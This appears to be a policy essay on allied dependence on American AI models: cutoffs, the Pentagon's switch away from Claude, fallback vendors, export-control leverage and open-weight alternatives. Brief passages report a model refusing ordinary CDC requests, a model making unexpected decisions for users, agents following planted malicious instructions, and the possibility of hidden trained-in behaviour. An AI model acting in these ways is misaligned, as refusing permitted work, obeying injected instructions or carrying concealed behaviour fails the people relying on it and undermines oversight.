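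The government ordering the cutoff would lose almost nothing directly. American companies pay 21 per cent federal tax on their profits, but Anthropic made an operating loss of about $1.3 billion in the first nine months of 2026. Even if a developer were profitable, the government would lose about $210 million in tax for each $1 billion of lost profit. Researchers studying asymmetric dependence usually compare what two countries would lose, but officials deciding on a cutoff may consider only how they expect companies and investors to react.

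Those companies may not speak with one voice, as Amazon's complaint about Fable 5 showed.

### Chips for China, the best case for commercial restraint

In April 2025 the Trump administration required a licence for sales to China of the H20, a chip that Nvidia had weakened to comply with earlier export limits. Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge on chips it could no longer sell there. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, argued in public and to the president that the ban would hand the Chinese market to Huawei, Nvidia's main Chinese competitor. In July the administration reversed itself, and in December it agreed to allow sales of the much stronger H200. Reiners writes that it did so because it reasoned that pressuring Beijing would only give market share to Huawei.

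This is some of the strongest evidence that sales matter in Washington. Officials in both parties regard China as the main military rival of the United States, yet the administration still gave way to a commercial argument. Such an argument might be even more persuasive when the customer is an ally.

Allies may not get a similar reversal, however. China had Huawei to turn to, while allies have no domestic developer of comparable strength. Nvidia also agreed to give the US government 15 per cent of its H20 revenue from China, and Trump set the government's share at 25 per cent for the H200. The government gets no such payment if a hospital in Lyon keeps its model. The H20 reversal also took about three months, longer than the cutoff in the example.

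The decision on the H20 also came too late for Nvidia to win back its Chinese customers. Chinese authorities discouraged companies from buying the chip, and Nvidia sold very few in China during the rest of 2025. An allied government could also keep customers from returning after a cutoff, at least in its public services.

### When sales did not matter

The administration has knowingly damaged the business of an American developer. In February 2026, during Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon over military use, Trump told all federal agencies to stop using the company's models. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* that a federal district court ruled in August that the government had retaliated against Anthropic and violated its right to free speech. In September a divided appeals court upheld the Pentagon's supply-chain-risk label, and Anthropic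 has asked for a rehearing.

Anthropic warned investors that it "may experience material revenue losses" from these events, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026). It also warned that restrictions like those of June could happen again. Companies tend to list even unlikely risks in investor disclosures, but Anthropic has already experienced both of these.

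Officials also have little reason to think, after June, that a short suspension is expensive. Anthropic's revenue grew by 144 per cent in the second quarter, which included most of the suspension, and by 47 per cent in the third. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) attributes the slowdown to weaker models, a strong competitor, customers' concerns about data retention and possibly the season, and does not mention the suspension. Officials looking for a precedent may overlook that these figures are a poor guide to the cost of withdrawing a model that customers depend on.

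The EU has tried to use the size of its market to secure a promise of access. In late June it joined Pax Silica, an American-led alliance to build an AI supply chain without China. Reiners reports that Roberto Viola, the EU's most senior digital official, went to Washington to sign the declaration and made guaranteed access to American chips and models his main request. He did not get even an informal assurance.

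Viola could not point to a European competitor comparable to Huawei. Reiners thinks Europeans may find Chinese open-weight models irresistible, because they perform comparably to American ones and cost much less to run. If European companies began moving to them in large numbers, American developers could argue in Washington, as Nvidia did in 2025, that restricting sales strengthens Chinese competitors.

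## What happens to a public service that relies on one vendor?

Lost sales may not deter a cutoff, so an ally has to estimate how much harm one would do. That depends on how much of their work its public services have handed to a model, and on whether people could still do that work without one.

The armed forces are among the most exposed public services. NATO's military command uses Maven, a system from the American company Palantir that combines satellite images, intelligence reports and other data. Staff use it to track Russian forces, analyse intelligence and plan operations, according to 24 Канал's *НАТО розгорнуло систему штучного інтелекту Palantir для відстеження військ Росії* (2026), which relays a report in The Times. Poland signed its own Maven contract in November (Adamowski, *Poland picks Palantir’s Maven to power military decision-making with AI*, 2026). The price was $300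 million, according to Udinmwen's *Poland is bringing Palantir into every military branch* (2026).

If Maven stopped, officers would go back to separate maps, databases and phone calls, and there might be too few of them to do the work. A 2024 study from Georgetown University found that an American corps using Maven could match the best targeting team of the 2003 Iraq war with about 20 people instead of about 2,000. Palantir says that neither it nor the US government could switch off NATO's system (Seyfferth, 2026, *Palantir versichert Europa*). The German armed forces have decided to do without it anyway.

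Police in the German state of Hesse have also used Palantir's software since 2017 to search several police databases at once. Without it, they would have to search them one by one. SK Telecom presumably went back to its earlier network defence tools when it lost Mythos.

Emergency services mostly use AI to help people who still do the job themselves. Copenhagen tested software from Corti, a Danish company, that listens to emergency calls and warns the dispatcher when a caller seems to be describing a cardiac arrest. In a randomised trial published in 2021, dispatchers who got the warnings recognised 93 per cent of confirmed cardiac arrests, compared with 90 per cent for those who did not, and chance could explain the difference. Copenhagen therefore has a good idea of what it would lose if the software stopped, but few other services know what they would lose without theirs.

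The London Ambulance Service (2025) tried a tool in its 999 control room that transcribes senior paramedics' telephone assessments and drafts their notes. The service expected the tool to let paramedics treat hundreds more patients a day. The NHS also tried Microsoft's Copilot, which relies heavily on OpenAI's models, with 30,000 staff. If either tool stopped, staff would write their own notes again and some patients would wait longer.

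The harm can also be indirect. The European Emergency Number Association's *Artificial intelligence handbook* describes software in Lombardy that calculates the fewest vehicles needed for the day's planned patient transport, which frees ambulances for emergency shifts. Losing this software could therefore leave fewer ambulances for emergencies. The handbook also describes an assistant based on a large language model that gives ambulance staff in Valle d'Aosta a second opinion. Staff could most easily do without this tool.

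### Why replacing a model takes months

Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* reports that installing a different model takes minutes, even on a classified military network. Most of the work is in adapting or replacing what people have built around the old model.

Programmers at the emergency call centre described at the beginning wrote the application's instructions by trial and error on one model. That model might reliably answer with a single urgency code, while another adds a sentence of explanation that the call centre's software cannot read. If the model can also look up addresses or open case files, its replacement may use those tools in the wrong order or when it should not. Moonshot, the Chinese developer of the open-weight model Kimi K3, warns that the model may make unexpected decisions for the user when a request is ambiguous. Woodward and Rogoyski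 report that Moonshot advises customers to set explicit limits.

The call centre then has to repeat its safety tests. Suppose the old model underrates 1 per cent of life-threatening calls and the new one 2 per cent. A test on 500 such calls would show about 5 errors for the old model and 10 for the new one, and chance alone often produces a gap of that size. With 3,000 calls the expected numbers are 30 and 60, a gap that chance would rarely produce. Clinicians have to judge every call in the test, and a small ambulance service might need months to collect enough calls.

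Switching to another model may also require new approvals. In the EU, software that helps decide how urgently a patient needs care usually counts as a medical device, and its manufacturer needs approval from an outside body. Replacing the model inside that software could well require a new assessment. Military systems have their own reviews. Lauren Kahn, a Georgetown researcher and former Pentagon official, told Scientific American that software changes at the Pentagon can be "excruciating" and that even installing Microsoft Office takes months.

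When a service switches models, staff also have to learn what mistakes the new one makes. People who have used a model for months know which answers to double-check. Kahn worries that at first they will look for the old model's errors while the replacement makes different ones.

Some staff may no longer be as good at working without any model. In a Polish study published in 2025, experienced doctors working without AI found precancerous growths in 28.4 per cent of colonoscopies before their clinics started using AI routinely, and in 22.4 per cent a few months afterwards. The study compared two periods, so differences between the patients or heavier workloads may explain part of the drop. But the result is a warning for any service whose fallback is to have staff work as they used to.

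### The Pentagon's break with Anthropic

The best-documented replacement of a frontier model in a public service was in the US government. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. In July 2025 Anthropic won a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million to spread AI across the Defense Department, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Notifies Lawmakers Anthropic Is a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026) reported that until early 2026 Anthropic supplied the only AI system that could run in the Pentagon's classified cloud. The American version of Maven also used Claude.

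The Pentagon and Anthropic fell out because the company refused to let Claude be used for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare. On 27 February, about an hour after Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models, the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced on social media that the Pentagon was designating the company a supply-chain risk. He signed the formal decision on 3 March, and Anthropic received it the next day, which is why some sources date the designation to February and others to March.

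Hegseth allowed up to six months for the change. On 5 March the department's chief information officer ordered its units to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days. (Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) dates this order to 6 March.) Either date puts the deadline at the start of September.

The military was using Claude in its strikes on Iran at the time, according to CBS News. In mid-March the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer said it would take more than a month just to start replacing the Anthropic products used in those operations (Bloomberg Government, *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says*, 2026). In June the department was still testing replacements from OpenAI, Google and xAI (Tech Times, *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude*, 2026). On 10 September Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology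 chief, said that about 90 per cent of the classified work had moved off Anthropic's products and that Maven had moved months earlier (Vincent, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, 2026).

The Pentagon had stopped using Claude by 5 October, according to a BBC report cited in 정 (2026), *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출*. That was seven months after the formal designation and about five weeks past the deadline. According to the report, the delay was due to the number of systems that contained Claude.

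The Pentagon had advantages that an allied hospital would lack in a cutoff. It chose the date, and the old model kept working during the switch. The Washington Times (2026) reported that Anthropic offered its models and engineers at nominal cost for as long as the transition took. OpenAI signed a deal for the classified networks within hours of the blacklisting. In June, by contrast, Anthropic's customers lost Fable 5 on the evening the government's letter arrived.

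But the Pentagon may also have been slower than most to replace Claude. Its security reviews are unusually strict, and it had little reason to rush while Claude still worked. Many civilian agencies stopped using Claude within days. The government's personnel office blocked it on 27 February, and the Treasury had removed it by the end of the following week. On 2 March the health department told its staff to "understand dependencies and identify potential alternatives". Ideally, they would have done this before the ban. Most of these agencies can't have depended on Claude for long, since Anthropic had agreed to supply the whole civilian government only the previous August.

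Litigation did not help anyone keep the model. In April an appeals court refused to suspend one of the two designations while it considered the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The California court ruled for Anthropic in August, exactly six months after the ban, when most of the work was already moving elsewhere. Its ruling did not cover the designation before the appeals court, which was made under a different law and stayed in place.

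The US District Court for the Northern District of California found it undisputed that Anthropic could not see, change or shut down a model once the Pentagon had installed it. Michael had argued that the company could disable Claude in the middle of a military operation. The court's finding makes Palantir's assurance about NATO more believable, provided that any language model in NATO's system also runs on machines that NATO controls.

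An installed model still becomes outdated. Anthropic cannot update it like ordinary software and has to train a replacement, which the Pentagon and its cloud providers test before use. The appeals court, quoted in Bot Mutiny, thought the company still had power over the Pentagon because the military could not use AI "trapped in amber". An ally with a copy of an American model would be in the same position. It could get through a crisis of several weeks but would fall behind in a two-year dispute.

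Michael now thinks it was a mistake that "the Pentagon was solely reliant on one model". The department's new suppliers are all American. That suits the Pentagon, because Washington is unlikely to cut off its own military, but allies have no such assurance.

### What a second vendor is worth

Governments do not cause most interruptions. On 19 July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. The company withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but staff had to repair many of the machines by hand. Many family doctors in England could not see patient records or book appointments. Researchers at the University of California San Diego later found signs of disruption at 759 of the 2,232 American hospitals they examined.

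A failure at one company can also take down two competing AI products. On 18 November 2025, Cloudflare, which many websites use to carry and protect their traffic, had an outage because a file in its own systems had grown too large. The worst of it lasted about three hours. Many users could not reach ChatGPT or Claude during the outage, so anyone who kept one website as a backup for the other could have lost both.

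Engineers have a simple way to include such shared failures in a calculation. Let *p* be the fraction of time that one vendor is unavailable, and *β* the share of its downtime with a cause that also stops the second vendor. If the remaining failures are independent, both vendors are down for this fraction of the time:

$$U=\beta p+\big((1-\beta)p\big)^2$$

Suppose each vendor's model is unavailable 0.5 per cent of the time. A service with one vendor would be without a model for about 44 hours a year. With two vendors that failed independently, both would be down at once for only 13 minutes a year. If 10 per cent of each vendor's downtime had a cause shared with the other, both would be down for almost 4.6 hours a year, including 4.4 hours from the shared cause.

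| Arrangement | Time without any model in a year |
|---|---|
| One vendor | 43.8 hours |
| Two vendors with independent failures | 13 minutes |
| Two vendors, 10 per cent of downtime shared | 4.6 hours |
| Three vendors, 10 per cent of downtime shared by all | 4.4 hours |
| Two vendors, 1 per cent of downtime shared | 39 minutes |

Adding a third vendor saves only about ten minutes if it shares the others' weakness. Choosing two vendors that have less in common helps far more.

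An 18-day suspension lasts 432 hours, nearly as long as ten years of ordinary outages at one vendor. A government could suspend two vendors under its jurisdiction at the same time. If Washington ordered both to stop for 18 days once in a hundred years, that would add an average of 4.3 hours of downtime a year, about as much as the technical failures the two vendors share. Such orders may come more often than once a century, since three of the eight cutoffs compared earlier date from 2025. However, the June order stopped only one developer's newest models.

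The average also doesn't show how much harder a long interruption is to cover. Suppose AI notes cut a call handler's time per call from ten minutes to eight. If a centre with 20 handlers on duty lost the notes, it would need 25 to answer the same calls. Overtime could cover an afternoon, but covering 18 days around the clock would take 270 extra eight-hour shifts by trained handlers.

### A fallback that works on the day

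To keep running if a government order cuts off its model, a service needs a fallback under different legal control. The fallback could be a domestic developer's model or an open-weight model on machines the service controls, even if it is weaker than the usual one. Its hosting and network connections matter too. A European model that runs in an American company's cloud could still stop if Washington sanctioned the customer, and a fallback that users reach through the same network company as the main model could fail along with it.

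The service must also have enough computing power reserved, because after a cutoff every hospital and ministry in the country might turn to the same domestic provider at once. A contract that only gives the right to buy capacity would then be of little use.

Regular tests show whether the fallback works. The simplest test sends some live calls to the second model, but if that model makes more mistakes, the test itself harms people. It is safer to give both models the same calls and show the dispatcher only the main model's answers. Clinicians can then compare the results, and the service collects the thousands of test calls it would otherwise have to find after a cutoff. The service should also practise the whole switch a few times a year, including logins and the connection to the case files.

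Someone has to decide in advance what triggers the switch. It is harder to notice that a model has started refusing some requests than that it has stopped completely. In 2025 the ordinary commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix this. An emergency service would need to count refusals and slow answers, and switch when they pass a set limit.

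Staff also need to practise the manual procedure. Working one shift a month without the model would show whether the paper forms still match the way the centre works, and would probably help staff keep their skills. It would also show how many people the centre needs without the model, so that it could arrange to borrow some from neighbouring services.

Notice periods in contracts help with the more ordinary ways of losing a model, such as retirement. Anthropic's published policy has been to give customers at least 60 days' notice before it retires one. That looks short for a hospital, given the Pentagon's seven months, and a hospital could reasonably ask for a year. A notice period can't delay a government order, but a contract could require the vendor to tell customers as soon as a government asks for a restriction, where the law allows it. In June, this might have given users an hour or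 two of warning, enough to switch to a fallback that was already running.

### What regulators require

Banks face the strictest rules. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act has applied to financial firms since January 2025. Before signing a contract for an important function, a firm must consider whether it could easily replace the supplier. It must have an exit plan and test its continuity plans at least once a year. The contract must set notice periods and require the supplier to keep providing the service during a transition period.

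European regulators can also supervise the most important suppliers directly. Their first list, in November 2025, named 19 companies, including the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, but not OpenAI or Anthropic.

In Britain, financial firms have had to show since March 2025 that they can keep important services running through severe but plausible disruptions. After June 2026, a bank would struggle to argue that the sudden loss of an American model is implausible. The Treasury can also designate critical suppliers for direct supervision, but it had not designated any by October 2025, when an Amazon cloud failure disrupted several British banks and the tax authority's website.

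Hospitals, power grid operators and public administrations have looser duties. The EU's NIS2 directive on cybersecurity requires them to plan for continuity and manage risks from their suppliers, but not to have a second supplier.

The EU AI Act classes systems that sort emergency calls or prioritize patients as high-risk. These systems must be robust and allow human oversight. The Act mentions backup plans as one way to achieve robustness but does not require a second model. These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed a delay that could last until December 2027. The Act does not apply to military systems such as Poland's Maven.

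### The cost of a spare

The main objection to keeping a second vendor is that it costs money that could pay for nurses or ambulances, and the backup model may be worse. A second vendor also gets access to sensitive data and gives attackers another way in.

It is unclear whether a replacement model has to be worse. Michael said that military users of Maven preferred newer versions of ChatGPT to Claude, but he had led the fight against Anthropic. Another official told Vincent that with Claude at home he could do in 20 minutes what took him four hours on government systems. He was complaining mostly about the Pentagon's platform, which did not let him build agents or connect the model to his email. A good replacement model can still leave users worse off if it lacks the old model's connections to other systems.

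Suppose an ambulance service handles 100,000 life-threatening calls a year, and its main model underrates the urgency of 1 per cent of them, or 1,000 calls. A fallback model under different legal control underrates 2 per cent. If the service used the fallback all year to be safe from a cutoff, it would underrate 1,000 more calls every year. If it used the fallback only during an 18-day cutoff, it would underrate about 50 more. If staff worked without any model during that cutoff, at an error rate of 4 per cent, they would underrate about 150 more.

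In this example, the fallback prevents about 100 mistakes, but only in a year with a cutoff. If cutoffs came once in 20 years, it would prevent an average of five a year, and a single ambulance service might do more good by spending the money on another crew. The case for a fallback is stronger when many services share it, because they can split the cost of hardware and testing. Norway and Britain agreed in November to explore secure hosting for public-sector computing (Teige, 2026, *Norway and Britain’s AI Pact*), but so far they have signed only a statement of intent.

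## What can allied governments do to secure access?

A fallback limits the damage after a cutoff, but allied governments would rather prevent one. So far they have mostly tried to do that by asking the US government to promise continued access.

### Guarantees

G7 leaders met in Evian, France, three days after Anthropic switched off Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Western allies arrived unsettled, according to Euronews' *AI takes centre stage at G7* (2026). Around the opening dinner on 15 June, several delegations talked, mainly with Lutnick, about giving "trusted partners" access to the most advanced American models. A diplomat quoted in *G7 leaders discuss plan to grant access to US AI models*, a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post, said the partners could be countries or companies.

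An ally should care whether the partner is the country or individual companies. If France is the partner, a hospital in Lyon has access because it is French, and Washington could not remove it without a dispute with France. If the partners are companies, Washington can approve a few large French firms, leave out the hospital, and later drop any of the firms with a phone call, as it did with SK Telecom. Project Glasswing and the list of 26 June both worked company by company. The Evian talks have produced no public scheme. Reiners wrote in October that American controls on frontier models had only tightened since the talks, although the June order had ended.

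Ten days after that dinner, the European Commission signed the declaration of Pax Silica, the American-led alliance on AI supply chains. The members promise to "endeavor" to give trusted partners access to the full range of AI technology, and the text contains no stronger guarantee. The Commission has confirmed that the declaration is a political statement without legal force, according to *EU joining Pax Silica comes at cost of AI independence* (Tao, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times that relays a Euronews report.

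The EU did get one informal assurance, though not the one its envoy wanted most. France had called the alliance an attempt to "colonize Europe", but Reiners reports that it dropped its objections after hearing that members would not have to copy American export controls, for example on the chipmaking machines of the Dutch company ASML. The United States remained free to decide who uses its models.

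Membership in Pax Silica is also an odd measure of trust, since the group includes Kazakhstan but not Canada. Bean's *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica* counts 24 countries in it, plus the EU and Taiwan.

On 15 November the United States signed a wider pact, the San Francisco Declaration, with Australia, India, Israel, Japan, South Korea, Qatar, Singapore, the United Arab Emirates and Britain. Maxwell (2026), in *US, Allies Sign AI Pact In SF*, reported that Germany, the Netherlands and Sweden would probably sign within days. 凤凰网's *美国联合9国签署AI供应链安全宣言，欧盟准备跟进* (2026), a Chinese report based on the Financial Times, added the European Commission to the likely signatories and noted that the existing signatories had agreed on no common list of controlled technologies and no binding rules. They planned five working groups, one on AI security and resilience.

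Times of Oman's *US, India and 8 other nations sign San Francisco Declaration* (2026) summarises the declaration, whose signatories recognise the importance of mutually beneficial access to new technology but write at much greater length about protecting it. They call for stronger enforcement of national policies that protect sensitive technologies, including software, from undue access. A commerce secretary could present an order like the one in June as such enforcement. An ally could object that the declaration also warns against disrupting digital platforms, but no court or panel would settle the dispute. Before the signing, EU countries had complained about vague definitions and risks to their regulatory autonomy, according to Euronews' *Trump's upgrade of US-led AI alliance runs into European resistance* (2026).

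Even a firmer promise of access may not hold in a dispute. In June 1973 Nixon promised to keep America's export commitments, and within two weeks his administration had banned soybean exports. A president who is angry with an ally has usually already accepted some damage to the relationship, so a promise that rests only on the relationship is weakest during a dispute, when the ally most needs it.

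A promise written into regulations would work somewhat better, mainly because it takes time to undo. Samsung and SK hynix, both from South Korea, a treaty ally, had standing American permission to send chipmaking tools to their own factories in China. BIS withdrew it in August 2025, but the withdrawal took effect only after 120 days, which gave the companies time to negotiate and prepare. By then Washington had offered annual approvals instead. A standing export licence for allied hospitals and emergency services, which BIS could cancel only with similar notice, would give them most of the time they need to change models. The licence would have to rule out "is informed" letters explicitly, because an official could otherwise use one to bypass the notice period within hours.

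Such a licence would also help in a scare like June's, when nobody was trying to punish an ally. Officials that Friday had no list of foreign users they already trusted. They might have exempted those users from the start if they'd had such a list. The licence would do little in a shortage, because it permits a sale but doesn't require anyone to make one.

Some people in Washington want to offer allies more. *An Allied World on the American AI Stack*, which Leicht wrote with three co-authors for the Foundation for American Innovation, a US think tank, sets out how the US government could promote AI exports to allies. He recommends that allied governments sign long-term agreements with developers, which would supply the state directly and set the terms for private firms' contracts under them. OpenAI's country deals are an early version, but he thinks most are too small to supply a whole economy.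 He argues to Washington that if relying on American AI looks unsafe, allies will spend their money on their own models and American firms will lose sales.

### Data centres in return for access

In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers charity that runs a podcast, Leicht said his preferred way for an ally to get a guarantee is to offer computing power in exchange. Developers are short of capacity, and a large data centre typically takes them 18 to 24 months to build. An ally that could offer a gigawatt in one to two years, with the land, power and permits arranged, would have something they want. In return, the developer would promise in writing to sell that country every model it sells on the ordinary American market.

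One proposal is for allied governments to sign agreements with the developers and leave the US government out. The example given is the technology deal between Britain and the United States, which stalled after Washington brought food safety standards into the talks. But the same example also counts against the developers, because OpenAI backed away from its part of the British buildout, citing copyright rules and energy prices.

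A promise of access matters less than the interest it gives the developer in keeping the ally supplied. A developer with a gigawatt of computing capacity in Norway has a reason to ask for an exemption for Norway when officials draft the next order restricting access. The developer also can't resell that capacity if the host country cuts its power. If a gigawatt earns $10 billion a year, losing it for 60 days would cost the developer about $1.6 billion on top of the lost allied sales.

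Tom Reed, who interviewed Leicht, doubted that this would help much, because a developer could not stop the government from blocking a model, as the SK Telecom case showed. Leicht considered the June order a distraction, since Americans lost Fable 5 too, so parity held. He sees these deals as insurance against a different outcome, in which American firms have plentiful frontier AI and foreign ones do not. He argues that Washington would struggle to justify that on security grounds while letting every American company buy the model.

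That seems right about what the deals can do, but parity does little for an allied hospital that loses its model at the same time as American users. Parity also failed for the stronger model. From 26 June, approved American institutions had Mythos 5 and allied ones did not. Leicht accepts that models like that need a different arrangement, in which allied firms would have to pass security standards that Washington sets. These standards would inevitably cover the firms' ties to China.

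A domestic data centre helps most in a shortage because the chips are in the country, but only if the contract reserves some of them for local users. Otherwise the developer in San Francisco still decides whose requests the chips serve.

In this bargain, the state mostly gives up electricity, land and political goodwill. In the Philippines, tens of thousands of people have protested against an industrial and data hub that the government agreed to host under Pax Silica. Maxwell reports official estimates that it could use 90 million litres of water a day, and activists say it would displace hundreds of Indigenous Ayta people. Caffarra (2026), in *‘Middle Power Leverage’ is a Trap for Europe's Industrial AI*, objects to the whole bargain. She objects less to the claim that Europe needs frontier models than to the suggestion that it should accept almost any terms to get them, including energy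 and permitting incentives for the big cloud companies. Her objection is strongest where the grid is already full, as in the Netherlands. Norway has cheap hydropower and could make the trade on much better terms.

### Chip machines and memory as counter-pressure

The United States depends on its allies too. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips. The mirrors in those machines come from Germany, and Japan supplies many of the chemicals and other tools used in chipmaking. SK hynix and Samsung in South Korea make most of the fast memory that sits beside the processor in an AI chip. Echikson, a fellow at CEPA, thinks Europeans underrate such strengths and should build on them, because they can achieve interdependence but not independence. In *Why the United States Needs Europe*, Bosticco (2026) makes a similar case to Americans, advising them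 to offer allies a stake in the technology rather than exploit their dependence.

An ally could threaten to retaliate if Washington restricted its access to a model. The Dutch government, for example, already decides which countries may buy ASML's best machines. It could delay licences for machines bound for the factories that make American AI chips until Washington restored access. If Washington expected the delay to do the US more harm than the restriction did it good, it would lift the restriction or, better, never impose it.

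If the Netherlands withheld ASML's EUV lithography machines to put pressure on Washington, it would first hurt Taiwan, where TSMC makes most of Nvidia's best chips. The effect would also be slow. ASML ships around 40 to 50 of these machines a year to customers who already run a few hundred. A three-month halt would hold back about a dozen, and the resulting loss of chips would show up perhaps a year later, whereas the June suspension lasted 18 days. Withholding memory chips would have a faster effect, since Nvidia can't ship a processor without them, but South Korea would be stopping its own largest export industry.

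Washington can retaliate in kind. ASML makes its light sources in San Diego, so the US could block parts that the Dutch need to build the machines. Leicht worries more about retaliation elsewhere, such as tariffs or an end to intelligence sharing, and says no clever AI policy can deal with that. An ally would need to be stronger in general. A European government that used its machines as leverage could probably also be accused of economic coercion, which the San Francisco signatories have promised to act against together.

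Japan's earlier attempt to use export controls against South Korea, another American ally, went badly. In July 2019, during a quarrel over wartime forced labour, Japan tightened export rules on three chemicals that South Korean chipmakers needed. South Korean production continued. Companies found other sources, the government paid domestic firms to develop substitutes, and some Japanese suppliers lost business they had held for years. Japan lifted the restrictions in 2023. ASML's machines are much harder to replace than those chemicals, so a Dutch threat would be stronger, but it would also give Americans a reason to look for alternatives.

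European countries would also have to agree among themselves. The Netherlands would bear most of the cost of a threat made on behalf of a hospital in Lyon. According to the Elcano Royal Institute's *Pax Silica*, Europe's lack of a coordinated semiconductor policy weakens its bargaining power, and the American security strategy treats a fragmented Europe as easier to manage.

Counter-pressure can help in a dispute but is close to useless in a scare, when officials act within hours for reasons unrelated to the ally. It may work best when nobody makes an explicit threat. Samsung and SK hynix, for example, had joined Glasswing by June without any public demand from Seoul. In a shortage, an ally could also trade what it makes for a share of the computing power, which both sides would find easier to describe as business.

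### Running a model at home

An ally could instead hold a model's weights itself. The highest-quality option would be a licensed copy of an American model on machines the state controls. This would be like the Pentagon's copy of Claude, which Anthropic could not shut down. Leicht recommends this for national security work, with a high-security data centre and a corresponding contract.

Washington would have to consent before a developer sent model weights to an ally, because that is the clearest case of an export. The ally could then requisition the copy on its soil, as France did with the pipeline compressors in 1982. Before signing, though, the government should check whether the developer encrypts the weights and the machines need a new key from California every month, because the developer could then disable the copy by withholding the key. Helberg (2026), the American official who runs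 Pax Silica, warns in *The Digital Sovereignty Trap* against hoarding a model that will be obsolete within the year, though obsolescence matters little in a short cutoff.

If Washington refuses access, allies could turn to companies such as Mistral in France and Cohere in Canada, which build capable models some way behind the frontier. Leicht suggests that European allies could keep Mistral in business as a joint fallback, but he is wary of the idea because staying close to the frontier gets more expensive as it moves, while most of the revenue goes to whoever leads. He also expects governments that have invested in a national champion to make their ministries use it, and gives the example of French civil servants who spend the first minutes of every meeting trying to use a domestic video tool before they give up and telephone.

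A government could avoid that by paying Mistral to hold capacity in reserve and keep a tested version of the call centre's application running, much as European states pay to keep gas in storage. The call centre would keep using the better model until that model became unavailable.

Open-weight models are the cheapest choice, and they trail the best closed models by less than many people assume. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), Sebastian Raschka calculated from general benchmark scores that the best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models. The best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind. The lag is longer in cybersecurity, where the research group Epoch AI put it at six to seven months in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026).

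For an emergency call centre, a three-month lag means returning to roughly last season's quality. For a cyber defence team, a six-month lag can mean using a model that never breaks into AISI's hardest test network instead of one that does every time. Open weights are therefore a good fallback for most public services in a dispute, scare or shortage, but a poor one in a shared emergency where the enemy launches cyberattacks. The lag could also grow, because the November rule on chips in overseas data centres makes it harder for Chinese laboratories to rent the computing power they train on.

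#### How much computing power a fallback needs

A model the size of Moonshot's earlier Kimi K2 has about a trillion weights, which take up 500 gigabytes when stored in four bits each. A single server with eight of Nvidia's H200 chips has about 1,100 gigabytes of memory, enough for the weights and the requests in progress.

Models produce text in tokens, pieces a little shorter than an English word. The table assumes that a server writes 2,000 tokens a second when many users share it, costs $400,000 and draws 13 kilowatts with cooling. These are rough figures. A server writes more tokens a second with good software, and fewer when it handles long documents or runs agents, because the model then reads far more than it writes.

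| | Emergency calls in one country | Ten million office workers |
|---|---|---|
| Use | 10 million calls a year, 1,000 tokens each | 100,000 tokens each in an eight-hour day |
| Load | About 1,600 tokens a second at five times the average | About 35 million tokens a second |
| Servers | One, or four with spares at two sites | About 17,400 |
| Hardware cost | $1.6 million | About $7 billion |
| Power | About 50 kilowatts | About 225 megawatts |

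Keeping the emergency number running costs less than a few ambulances and their crews, though a team of engineers on call around the clock might cost as much each year as the one-time purchase of the servers. Keeping the whole economy running would take nearly 140,000 chips, which nobody would buy just to leave idle.

If an ally already hosts a data centre owned by others in return for access, its government could try to requisition the chips in a cutoff and use them to run open-weight models. It would need a law that allows this and staff who can operate the machines after the owner locks them remotely. As far as is publicly known, no ally has prepared for this.

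### Relying on Chinese weights

The best open-weight models are Chinese, and Europeans have only recently come to share American worries about Chinese technology. Reiners calls the timing unfortunate. The EU now classes China as a "systemic rival", and France and Germany are pushing for a tool that could close whole markets to Chinese goods.

Beijing can't switch off downloaded weights, and they can't send data home from machines without an outside connection. The developer could still have trained in behaviour that testers miss, and the models have some weaknesses that anyone can exploit. In 2025 the US Commerce Department's testing centre reported that agents running on DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times as likely as those running on American frontier models to follow planted malicious instructions. The centre belongs to the department that issued the June order and has an interest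 in the result, but anyone with the weights can repeat the test. An agency that only uses a model to transcribe and sort calls, with a person reading the output, runs much less risk than one that lets the model act.

Future supply is less certain. Leicht asks whether Chinese companies would keep publishing their best models once other countries relied on them. If they stopped, an ally would keep the models it had already downloaded but would fall behind.

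The bigger risk probably comes from Washington. SK Telecom lost access to Mythos over alleged ties to China. If American officials vet foreign firms for such ties before giving them access to the strongest models, a telecoms company with Kimi on its servers may fail, and its fallback would then have caused the loss of access it was meant to guard against. An ally could reduce this risk by keeping Chinese weights out of the few organisations that need Mythos-class access and giving them Ergo instead, since Washington can't recall Ergo's weights from anyone who has them. The switch would set back the quality of their fallback by about three months.

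### Building a shared frontier model

All of these options leave the ally behind the frontier or dependent on someone's goodwill. In *Import Imperatives*, Leicht advised middle powers to accept this and import the best models on well-drafted terms. He thought they were extremely unlikely ever to build a frontier model, and he called the belief that they should build one the core mistake in their strategy.

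One estimate made after the June suspension put the cost of building an allied frontier AI company at about $500 billion over four years. The EU, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, Japan and South Korea would be invited to join, and would irrevocably commit all the money on the first day. The company would be organised like an American laboratory, with highly paid researchers and very little political interference, and each government would name one person to deal with it. It would need about 3 million chips of Nvidia's Blackwell generation. At 1.5 to 2 kilowatts each with cooling, these would draw 4.5 to 6 gigawatts, the output of about five large nuclear reactors.

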